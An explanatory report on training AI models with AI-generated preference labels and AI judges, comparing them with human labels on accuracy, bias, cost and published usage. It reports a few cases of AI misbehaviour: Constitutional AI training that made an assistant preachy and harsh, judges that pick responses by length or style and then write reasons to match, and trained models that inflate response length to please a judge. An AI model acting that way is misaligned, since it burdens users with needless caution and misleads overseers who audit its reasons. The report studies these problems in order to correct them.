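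The first stage produces example answers. The researchers give a model trained only to be helpful a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. After the model answers, they ask it to criticise its answer according to a principle drawn at random, and to rewrite the answer to address the criticism. In the wifi example, the model first recommends an app, then criticises that answer because hacking invades the neighbour's privacy, and rewrites it to advise against hacking. The model repeats this until there are four revisions, and the researchers train a fresh model on them, along with ordinary helpful answers.

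The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a revision without a criticism worked almost as well. The researchers kept the criticisms partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two responses to each prompt, and a judge compares them by answering a multiple-choice question. One version of the question asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Each comparison uses one of the 16 principles, again drawn at random. Bai and colleagues found that this variety made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout.

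They also found that soft labels, which are probabilities, worked much better than hard labels of 0 or 1. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it usually named a winner, and the probability then jumped to nearly 0 or 1. They therefore limited these probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a target score gap of 4.6 points between the two responses, while a label of 0.60 corresponds to only 0.41. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

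Even so, too much training made the assistant preachy. It could be overly harsh, or add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Rewriting a principle is much faster than retraining a workforce, which is an advantage over human labels, but a poorly worded principle can affect thousands of labels.

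### UltraFeedback

Constitutional AI compares responses from one model, whereas *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used one judge to score answers from many models and build a public training dataset. Four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answered each of 63,967 prompts, which came from six existing datasets. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so a family's typical style would appear in both good and bad answers. This should make it harder for a reward model to mistake style for quality.

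GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written description of each score and gave a reason for each rating. To turn the scores into comparisons, the researchers averaged each answer's four scores and treated the answer with the higher average as the winner.

Weighting the scores equally can determine which answer is preferred. Suppose GPT-4 gives answer A scores of 5, 3, 4 and 4, and answer B scores of 3, 5, 5 and 4, where the first score is for following instructions. B wins with an average of 4.25 to A's 4.0. If following instructions counted double, A would win by 4.2 to 4.0 with the same scores.

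GPT-4 also gave each answer a single overall score without seeing the other answers. A reward model trained on these scores predicted people's choices in WebGPT, a set of human comparisons, 62.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for one trained on the four separate scores. Cui and colleagues think that separate scores may be more precise, or that seeing all four answers together may have kept GPT-4's scoring consistent. The experiment changed both at once, so its results can't separate the two explanations. Scoring answers together also makes it harder to correct for the effect of their order, because four answers have 24 possible orders.

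### Scoring with a rubric

The simplest rubrics are the same for every response. The judge prompt in *Thinking Without Words* (2026), for example, includes criteria such as accuracy and clarity and a scoring scale from 0 to 10. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI had GPT-4o and o3-mini write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question. A fixed list of general criteria did worse because it missed the requirements specific to each question.

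In one version, a judge marks every item as met or not met. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets item $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the item's weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and items about avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Suppose a question about chest pain has one item of each kind, for a total weight of 2.9, and the essential item is to tell the person to seek emergency care. A response that leaves out only that advice scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.66. A response that gives the advice but misses the important and optional items gets the same score, because their weights also add up to 1.0.

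In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) criticise adding up points this way because very different responses can get the same reward. They instead estimate quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, accounting for how well each item separates the current responses. Gunjal and colleagues tried a simpler alternative, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. This worked better than their fixed weights but makes it harder to see why a response scored well.

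Rubrics can also lose their value during training, because an item no longer helps to tell responses apart once they all meet it. *EvoRubrics* (2026) tries to prevent this by training a rubric-writing model alongside the assistant.

Whether a person or a model writes the rubric makes little difference if the writer has a good answer to work from. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, assistants trained with doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%. Assistants trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the model had reference answers and 32.0% when it did not. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so the assistants may have learned partly to satisfy that judge.

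The choice of judge has a large effect even when the rubrics stay the same. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. Training with some judges also led to longer responses. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the trained model's responses reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 4% before training.

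Combining two judges helped only when the researchers accounted for each judge's uncertainty. They calculated each judge's average rating from the probabilities it assigned to the possible ratings, then weighted that average by $1/(1+v)$, where $v$ is the variance of the rating. For example, a judge certain of a 4 gets a weight of 1. A judge split evenly between 1 and 5 has an average of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. The researchers also ignored responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. Together, these steps raised the HealthBench score to 0.364.

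### Reward models that reason in text

The reward models described in earlier sections output only a number. Newer ones write an assessment first, and developers train them to write assessments that lead to the right verdict.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a model that writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the responses according to them and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. During training, the model receives a reward of 1 if it gives its highest score to the response that an existing dataset marks as best, and −1 otherwise.

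DeepSeek-GRM's assessments vary from one run to the next, so a developer can run it repeatedly and add up the scores. Suppose three runs give response A scores of 7, 6 and 8, and response B scores of 7, 7 and 6. The first run is a tie and the second favours B, but A wins 21 to 20. With 32 runs, DeepSeek-GRM's average result on four sets of tests rose from 69.9 to 71.0. It reached 72.8 when a second model picked out the more reliable half of the runs. Lee and colleagues had found that averaging over several explanations made PaLM 2's labels worse. PaLM 2 had no special training as a judge, which may explain the difference.

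Meta's J1 learns to judge responses without any human-labelled pairs. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 pairs in which they already knew, or assumed, which response was better. For maths problems, the worse response had the wrong answer. For ordinary requests, a model altered the request slightly and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse response to the original. J1 earned a reward only if it chose correctly with the two responses shown in both orders, which discouraged it from favouring a response because it came first or second.

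This training seems to teach a judge to spot mistakes more than to predict what people prefer. The larger J1 model chose correctly in 72.9% of pairs with checkable answers, up from 65.7% for the Llama model it started from. On pairs that people had judged by preference, its accuracy barely rose, from 65.9% to 66.3%.

Written reasoning can also make a label look easier to check than it is. If training rewards only the final choice, a judge can pick a response for its length or style and then produce reasons to match. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, found evidence of this in a model that writes a rubric, compares the responses on each item and then chooses one. Rewarding only the final choice raised the accuracy of those choices from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of the item-by-item judgments fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

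To correct this, Chen and colleagues trained a second model that sees only one item at a time and doesn't know the final choice. They rewarded the judge for agreeing with this model, and used reference rubrics to guide which items the judge wrote. Item-by-item accuracy rose to 65.8%, and accuracy on the final choice rose to 76.7%. They measured accuracy against people's written feedback, which another AI model had reorganised into item-by-item judgments, so the exact figures depend partly on that model. About a third of the item judgments were still wrong, and a person who audits AI labels by reading the reasons could easily be misled.

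### The human input that remains

In all these designs, people choose the prompts, the judge and the wording of its instructions, even when no person labels any pairs. The designs differ more in who sets the criteria and where the labels come from.

| Design | Who set the criteria | Judge | Source of the labels or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | Researchers, in 16 principles | Anthropic's models | People for helpfulness, AI for harmlessness |
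| *UltraFeedback* | Researchers, in scoring guides | GPT-4 | AI |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | AI models, mostly from reference answers | GPT-4o-mini | AI |
| DeepSeek-GRM | The judge, for each prompt | DeepSeek-GRM | Existing preference datasets, for training the judge |
| *J1* | The judge, for each prompt | A retrained Llama model | The way researchers built the pairs, for training the judge |

People can also write the rubrics. In *Autorubric* (2026), experts wrote about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash only checked whether each response met them.

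The constitution replaced only some of Anthropic's human data. Anthropic trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and Anthropic used human labels to train the helpful model that wrote the first drafts. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles ad hoc for research, and they think a wider group should develop future ones.

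A judge model's labels also reflect its earlier training on human preferences. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, and Meta trained its Llama assistants on labellers' comparisons. If those labellers favoured long or flattering answers, the judge may favour them too, and so may a new assistant trained on its labels. AI labels therefore aren't independent of human labels, although it can be hard to work out whose judgments they reflect.

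This link to people can become very weak. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge for a model aimed at Indian languages. Two models wrote the responses, a third chose between them, and the judge learned from those choices. Its developers hadn't checked it against the preferences of people who speak the languages. They also found that limiting the length of its output lowered its score on a standard test from 88.3 to 83.7, because it sometimes ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

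Anthropic still trains Claude with both human feedback and principles. Its current policy on training data lists carefully prepared examples, feedback and ratings from people, and methods such as Constitutional AI that train Claude to follow principles. Anthropic's reviewers also judge safety, so the policy doesn't match the 2022 split between human and AI labels. The principles also cover more than avoiding harm. Claude's constitution includes privacy, freedom from undue surveillance and individual wellbeing among the values Claude may have to weigh. The policy doesn't explain what happens when a reviewer prefers one response and a principle supports another.

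## Do AI labels train models as well as human labels?

For short summaries, AI labels have trained models about as well as human labels. For open-ended conversation the evidence is mixed, and for specialist work there is little direct evidence.

Researchers can compare AI labels with human labels in several ways. They can count how often the two match on the same pair of responses, which is easy but assumes that the human label is the right target. A more useful test is to train one model on each kind of label and ask people which model's responses they prefer. Neither test shows whether the responses are correct, so researchers can also give both models questions with known answers. Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on another. For example, AI labels that reward a confident tone could match people's choices and produce an assistant that people like, without improving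 its arithmetic.

### Google's comparison of RLAIF and RLHF

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2023. They trained copies of a small PaLM 2 model in the same way, except that one copy's reward model learned from human labels and the other's from labels produced by the largest PaLM 2 model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully and answering harmlessly. People then judged the models' responses, with three raters for each item.

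Raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful answers, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In direct comparisons between the two trained models, raters preferred the AI-trained one 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. The AI-trained model did better on harmlessness. Raters considered 88% of its responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained model and 64% for the starting model.

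Length explained more than half of both trained models' apparent improvement over the starting model. Their summaries averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. Lee and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating how the chance of winning varied with the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then calculating the win rate for summaries of equal length. The adjustment lowered both models' win rates over the starting model by 12 percentage points, from 71% to 59% for the model trained on AI labels and from 73% to 61% for the model trained on human labels.

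With the best prompts, the AI labels matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues note that people agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of the summary pairs. This comparison is biased in favour of the AI judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries where the human labeller had been highly confident.

A reward model's accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the assistant it would produce. On helpfulness, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted 67.8% of human choices and the one trained on human labels predicted 76.0%, yet people liked the resulting assistants equally. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) similarly reports that one reward model beat the researchers' AI judge on RewardBench 2, a standard test, but labels based on the reward model's scores produced much worse assistants in early experiments.

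The study has limits. The trained model was small, the responses were short, and on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the researchers adjusted for length.

### Newer comparisons

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the comparison in *RLTHF* (2025), with GPT-4o supplying the AI labels. They used the same two sources, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, but trained with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model with its starting model. The table shows how often the trained model won.

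| Task | AI labels from | Finished models judged by | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 Large | People | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers, Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 Large | People | 63% | 64% |
| Summaries, Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Summaries, Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.4% | 60.2% |
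| Conversations, Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 55.7% |

The studies found similar results for summaries but not for conversation, where GPT-4o's labels produced no improvement. GPT-4o is newer and more capable than PaLM 2, so a weaker judge probably doesn't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues deliberately did little to tune their labelling prompt and used a different training method, which may have affected the result. Claude's own preferences may also have affected it.

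There appears to be no public comparison of this kind with a late-2026 model as the judge. Today's judges are far more capable, so these figures probably understate how well AI labels work on tasks where the judge's main weakness was ability. The figures are less informative about problems that come from a judge's preferences.

Neither study tested its models on questions with known answers. The closest evidence is a small check by Lee and colleagues, in which people ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence. It found no significant difference between the two kinds of label. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench results are also relevant, but they compare rubrics written by doctors with rubrics written by models, both applied by the same AI judge.

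### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

The AI model that labels the data doesn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. Lee and colleagues replaced their labeler, the largest PaLM 2 model, with one the same size as the model in training. The smaller labeler agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time, but people still preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. With the large labeler, the figure was 71%, which is not significantly higher.

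Another experiment removed the reward model and had the judge score each response from 1 to 10 during training. On the helpfulness task, people preferred the trained version 66% of the time, even though the judge was the same model as the starting model. This may work because a model can often recognise a better answer than the one it would usually write.

Training on AI labels only works for differences the judge model can detect. Xu and colleagues tried five rounds of relabelling and retraining with no human labels, and accuracy on the conversation data went from 75.0% to 75.7%. When the judge and the model it grades make the same factual error, the judge will tend to reward the false answer, and repeating the process will not correct it.

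### Favouring familiar text

AI judges often prefer their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer:

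$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared with and without a rubric. It was smaller in longer consultations with simulated patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

This doesn't require a model to recognise its own writing. A model that treats a certain drug as the right choice will recommend it and also give high ratings to answers that recommend it. The measure also compares judges only with each other, so it can't show which was right. But the effect on training is the same either way, because the new assistant learns the judge's opinions along with its standards.

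AI judges also favour responses from their own model family. For *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four older families of open-weight models. They measured bias by comparing how much different judges supported the same family's responses. The bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families and was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family's responses with its support for other families' responses, made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased. But Qwen's responses were the best of the four, so every judge tended to support them.

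The bias seems to arise partly because judges favor text to which they assign a higher probability. On average, a judge gave each word piece in its own family's responses about twice the probability it gave those in other families' responses. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated bias by 61%, though that doesn't prove predictability was the cause.

A third experiment found no such favouritism when models judged selections from a list instead of prose. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rate one another's choices. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. But the preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges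 that gave nearly everything the same scores. This fits the idea that familiar wording causes much of the bias, but choosing story elements is very different from answering medical questions.

Chae and colleagues found that judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on average, on a 7-point scale, when told it was their own than when told it came from another language model, regardless of who had made it. Developers should therefore hide authorship from judges, which is easy. They can also use judges from several model families, as Ansari and colleagues recommend, but Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up changed 18.5% of its verdicts relative to a balanced panel. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes checking a judge's scores for its own responses against trusted reference judgments. This separates bias from real quality, but someone has to supply the reference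 judgments.

### Order, length and other surface features

The order of the responses still strongly affects some judges. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping two responses reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Randomness alone can't explain this, because if a judge picks response A with probability $p$ whatever the order, two verdicts will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%.

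The usual remedy is to average the judge's labels over both orders. This turns every pair whose label changes with the order into a tie, so the developer loses whatever the judge might have noticed about the responses themselves. With a judge like Gemma, most of the dataset would become ties, so replacing the judge would be better than correcting it.

Length can also outweigh content for AI judges. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI judges still gave long medical answers high scores after researchers paired the answers with unrelated questions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that AI judges' preferences among answers with citations differ substantially from people's, and sometimes depend on superficial features such as length or the year of the cited source. It suggests letting judges open the cited documents and giving them field-specific rubrics.

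*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) finds the internal patterns that carry position and length bias in open-weight judges and switches them off. Customers of closed models can't do this because they don't have access to the model's internal workings. The same technique could also strengthen the bias.

### Specialist fields and contested values

In specialist fields, agreement between AI judges can be mistaken for accuracy. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used one model to label 2,400 responses and three others to label them again as a check. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in only 1.2%, so the labels don't depend much on which model produces them. But all four models could misread the law in the same way, and only a comparison with lawyers' judgments would reveal it.

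*EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions that executives face, favours human experts for open-ended tasks. The one AI judge its researchers tried showed biases known from earlier work, though one judge is weak evidence about others. The researchers admit that experts are hard to schedule and that testing new models would mean repeating much of the study. Lee and colleagues likewise recommend carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

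When people's values differ, a single AI judge can hide the disagreement just as a majority vote does. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) retains people's views by having two to six annotators compare responses to each prompt and explain what private information each response leaked or what useful information it left out. In one version, an AI judge reads these notes when it scores new responses to the same prompt. In another, a reward model learns from all the notes and then scores responses without them. The first version uses the human reasons directly but needs notes for every training prompt, while the second can handle new prompts but may lose details.

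### Sending only some comparisons to people

Some researchers combine human and AI labels, and try to use human labelers where AI labels are most likely to be wrong. Pooling the two kinds of label may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting summaries beat the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

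Human labels can serve as examples for AI judges. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, AI judges received essentially the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs from the human-checked set. Another option is to select which pairs to label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this as a problem of experimental design, because generating extra responses is cheap compared with human labelling.

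Xu and colleagues use the reward model to find doubtful labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on the results. They then calculate, for each pair, the score of the response GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected:

- A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices, so they keep it.
- A gap near zero or slightly below means that the reward model has found no clear reason for the label, and people label some of these pairs.
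- A large negative gap means that the label contradicts the general pattern, so they reverse it without asking anyone.

Each round trains the next reward model on the human labels, each counted several times, and the most trusted AI labels. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset. With human labels for 6% of the conversation data, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, and to 91.8% after the last step. With human labels for 7% of the summary data, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, and then to 89.6%.

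Assistants trained on the mixed labels also did better on conversations, with a win rate of 58.1%, compared with 55.7% for human labels alone and 52.5% when people labelled the same number of pairs, chosen at random. Xu and colleagues think their method beat full human labelling because it filtered out careless or unusual human choices.

These results may be optimistic. Reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels predicted only 72% to 79% of human choices on data from the same two sources. An accuracy of 91.8% suggests that the labels Xu and colleagues treated as human were unusually predictable, so the method may save less on noisier data.

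The method can also miss biases that GPT-4o applies consistently. If GPT-4o always favors longer answers, the reward model will learn that pattern, and the affected pairs will appear to have the most reliable labels in the set. Xu and colleagues have people check some of these confident labels, but the checks cover less than 0.1% of the data. They would reveal if GPT-4o was doing the task wrong altogether, but probably not if it had a moderate bias.

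### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Statistical methods can correct for consistent biases in AI labels by measuring how they differ from human labels and removing the difference from training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to DPO. Their method needs a large set of $N$ comparisons with AI labels and a smaller set of $n$ comparisons with both AI and human labels.

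Let $\ell(\hat z)$ be the DPO loss on a comparison with its AI label, and $\ell(z)$ the loss with its human label. The corrected loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left[\ell(\hat z_j) - \ell(z_j)\right]$$

The first part is ordinary DPO on the AI labels. The second part estimates the error that the AI labels introduce into the loss. This part is zero for pairs on which the person and the AI judge agree.

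Suppose the AI judge picks the longer response 70% of the time in both sets, while people pick it 55% of the time in the smaller set. Ordinary training would teach the assistant that longer responses win 70% of comparisons. The correction subtracts the 15-point excess without changing any individual AI label, so the assistant learns from an effective rate of 55%.

The weight $w_j$ is needed when different models wrote the responses in the two sets. It equals the probability of both responses under the model that wrote the large set, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the small one. A pair that is twice as likely to occur in the large set counts double. When the same model wrote both sets, every weight is 1.

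Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting assistant can fall short of the ideal one, under several assumptions:

- The Bradley-Terry formula describes human choices, and the assistant is capable of representing the ideal behaviour.
- The two sets overlap, so that no relevant kind of response is almost absent from the human-labelled one.
- The range of possible assistants is not too complex for the amount of data.
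- The AI judge and people disagree on a limited fraction of pairs, $\nu$.

Leaving aside constants and errors in the weights, the limit is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\nu}{n}}$$

A better judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed. If the judge disagrees with people on 25% of pairs, the second term is as small as it would be with four times as many human labels and no judge.

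The overlap assumption is the easiest to violate in practice. A company might have human labels for last year's model and AI labels for this year's model, which writes in ways the old one never did. Some weights would be very large, and a few human choices would dominate the correction. The method also takes human labels as correct, so it would restore any human bias.

To test it, the researchers randomly reversed 40% of the labels in human-labelled datasets to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the human labels on 20% of the pairs. They also ran a test with two AI models, with the larger one standing in for people. The figures show how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses when the model's output was close to deterministic.

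| Task | Reference labels | Imperfect labels | Mixed, uncorrected | Mixed, corrected | All reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | People | 40% reversed at random | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Conversation | People | 40% reversed at random | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversation | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the loss in the first two rows, but random reversals only make the labels noisier, without biasing them towards long answers or a familiar style. The last row is more realistic because the smaller model's errors presumably have patterns, and there the correction closed only about 60% of the gap. None of the experiments combined a real AI judge with real human labels. They also didn't include a model trained on this method's human labels alone, so they don't show how much the AI labels added.

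Xia and colleagues also offer a version that directly estimates how often people would prefer the new assistant's responses to the starting model's, without relying on the Bradley-Terry formula. Errors in the judge and in the weights do less damage because they matter mainly in combination, but the developer has to generate and judge new responses throughout training. In one test on summaries, again with an AI model in place of people, this version raised the win rate from 66% to 72%, while using reference labels throughout gave 85%.

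*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that uses a judge's rates of correct and false approval to improve estimates of a model's performance. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. If it approves 66% of a model's responses, the true share of good ones is (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 60%. This corrects the overall share but doesn't identify which labels were wrong.

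### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67 in 2023. The AI figure covers two runs of GPT-4, one for each order of the two summaries being compared, with 830 tokens (word pieces) of input and 61 of output per run. The human figure uses the price of Google's labelling service, about $0.11 per 50 words, for a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. *JudgeLM* (2023) gives a similar price, about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or $0.04 each.

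The human price is for quick work. Three people spending 10 minutes each on a pair, as in the earlier estimate for contractors, would cost $14 to $17 at $20 an hour and $107 to $125 at $150 an hour. The table applies these prices to 40,000 pairs. The cost of the mixed designs includes AI labels for every pair and human labels for either 6% of pairs, as Xu and colleagues used for conversations, or 20%, as in Xia and colleagues' experiments.

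| Design | One quick human label per pair | Three generalists, 10 minutes each | Three specialists, 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| AI labels plus 6% human | $4,000 | $37,000 to $42,000 | $260,000 to $302,000 |
| AI labels plus 20% human | $7,800 | $117,000 to $136,000 | $860,000 to $1.0 million |
| Human labels only | $26,800 | $570,000 to $670,000 | $4.3 million to $5.0 million |

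Quick human labels cost 11 times as much as AI labels, and careful specialist labels cost roughly 1,800 to 2,100 times as much. But specialists are most useful on questions where the AI judge is least reliable, so replacing them saves the most money and also carries the greatest risk. Having specialists label 6% of the data keeps some of their knowledge for about a sixteenth of the price of having them label all of it.

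The price of AI labels is also easy to underestimate. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, a judge that wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each order would cost $0.29 per pair. Running the original short prompt 32 times, the number of runs in DeepSeek-GRM's test, would cost $0.91, more than the quick human label. Prices have changed since then, so these figures show how the method affects the cost, not what a developer pays now. They leave out the cost of testing prompts, training labellers and checking the results.

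### Is agreement with people the right target?

The case for cheap AI labels rests largely on how often they match human choices, but choosing an AI judge by its agreement with people can mean choosing a less accurate one. Suppose people pick the correct answer in 80% of comparisons about facts. A judge that copies them perfectly agrees with them 100% of the time and is right 80% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, agrees with them in only 74% of comparisons (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong).

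Defenders of AI labels can reply that this objection applies equally to human labels, which are also unreliable if people reward fluent mistakes. *Opening LLM Judges* therefore treats agreement with human labels as a noisy target, not as the truth. On matters of taste, such as how warm a greeting should be, there may be no standard beyond what people prefer, in which case agreement is a sensible measure.

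When an answer can be right or wrong, the better remedy is to give the judge more information. In the human checks for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the correct answer and put correctness first. They considered length, fluency and formatting only to break ties, and could say that both responses were bad. An AI judge can follow the same rules for less money.

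This reply doesn't help when nobody has a reference answer, as with an unusual diagnosis or a new legal argument. An expert can examine the patient or read the case law, while an AI judge that sees only two responses has to rely on what it learned in training. Giving the judge search tools and source documents narrows this gap, but a developer still needs experts to judge a sample of the same cases to measure by how much.

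## How large has the AI share become?

In most recent published training recipes, AI models write nearly all the responses and make nearly all the judgments. Developers still use human labels to train many of the reward models that make those judgments. NVIDIA, which publishes unusual detail, used more human labels for its Nemotron 3 models than it did in 2024. The proportions for closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude are not public.

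### A share of what?

Suppose a developer buys 20,000 human labels, generates 80,000 AI labels, and trains a reward model on all 100,000. The model then scores 2 million responses during the assistant's training. AI produced 80% of the stored labels, about 99% of all 2.1 million judgments (labels and scores combined), and 100% of the responses. The developer could truthfully report any of these figures as the AI share.

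The 80% figure is the best guide to whose preferences the assistant learns, because the reward model produces the 2 million scores by applying what it learned from the labels. If the developer trained for twice as long, the human share of judgments would fall to about 0.5%, but the assistant would still be learning from the same people. Even a share of labels can obscure who judged which qualities. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiment, 57% of the comparisons had AI labels, but these were the comparisons for harmlessness, while humans labeled those for helpfulness.

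NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* that each update in Super's main stage of reinforcement learning used a batch of 8,192, with 16 responses per prompt, and that it used the version of the model from after 120 updates. If the batch size counts responses, as it does for NVIDIA's specialist models, a reward model or an automatic checker scored about 983,000 responses in this stage alone. By contrast, NVIDIA's public HelpSteer3-Preference dataset contains 40,476 human-labelled comparisons.

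The number of AI judgments also depends on how the developer sets up the comparisons. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a reward model to compare every pair of responses to the same prompt, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 responses. For Nemotron 3.5 Super's chat specialist, NVIDIA compared each response with one fixed response from Google's Gemma 4, which would take 16 comparisons for the same number of responses. With 16 responses, the first method produces 7.5 times as many AI judgments as the second, with no change in the human work.

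### What developers have published

The table draws on reports in which Meta, NVIDIA and Google describe how they post-trained their open models. Besides *Llama 2*, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, these are NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The last column covers training examples that models wrote.

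| Report | Date | Human labels | AI labels and automatic rewards | Model-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | July 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons, plus public datasets | Reward model scores | Responses that the reward model scored highest |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | June 2024 | About 10,000 | Up to 300,000 comparisons, mostly ranked by a reward model | Over 98% of fine-tuning data, including comparisons |
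| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | July 2024 | Collected over several rounds | Earlier Llama 3 models graded code | Over 2.7 million programming examples |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | March 2025 | Used for reward models, no count | Code execution and known maths answers | Gemma learned from a larger model, no share given |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, *Nemotron 3 Super* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | December 2025 to June 2026 | For Nano and Super, HelpSteer3 and part of a set of about 140,000 LMArena votes. Super added newer human data | Reward models that compare responses, and automatic checks | For Ultra, millions of maths and programming solutions |
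| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | July 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | October 2026 | "Newly collected preference data", with no count or source | A reward model, automatic checks and an AI judge | Financial questions and solutions, among others |

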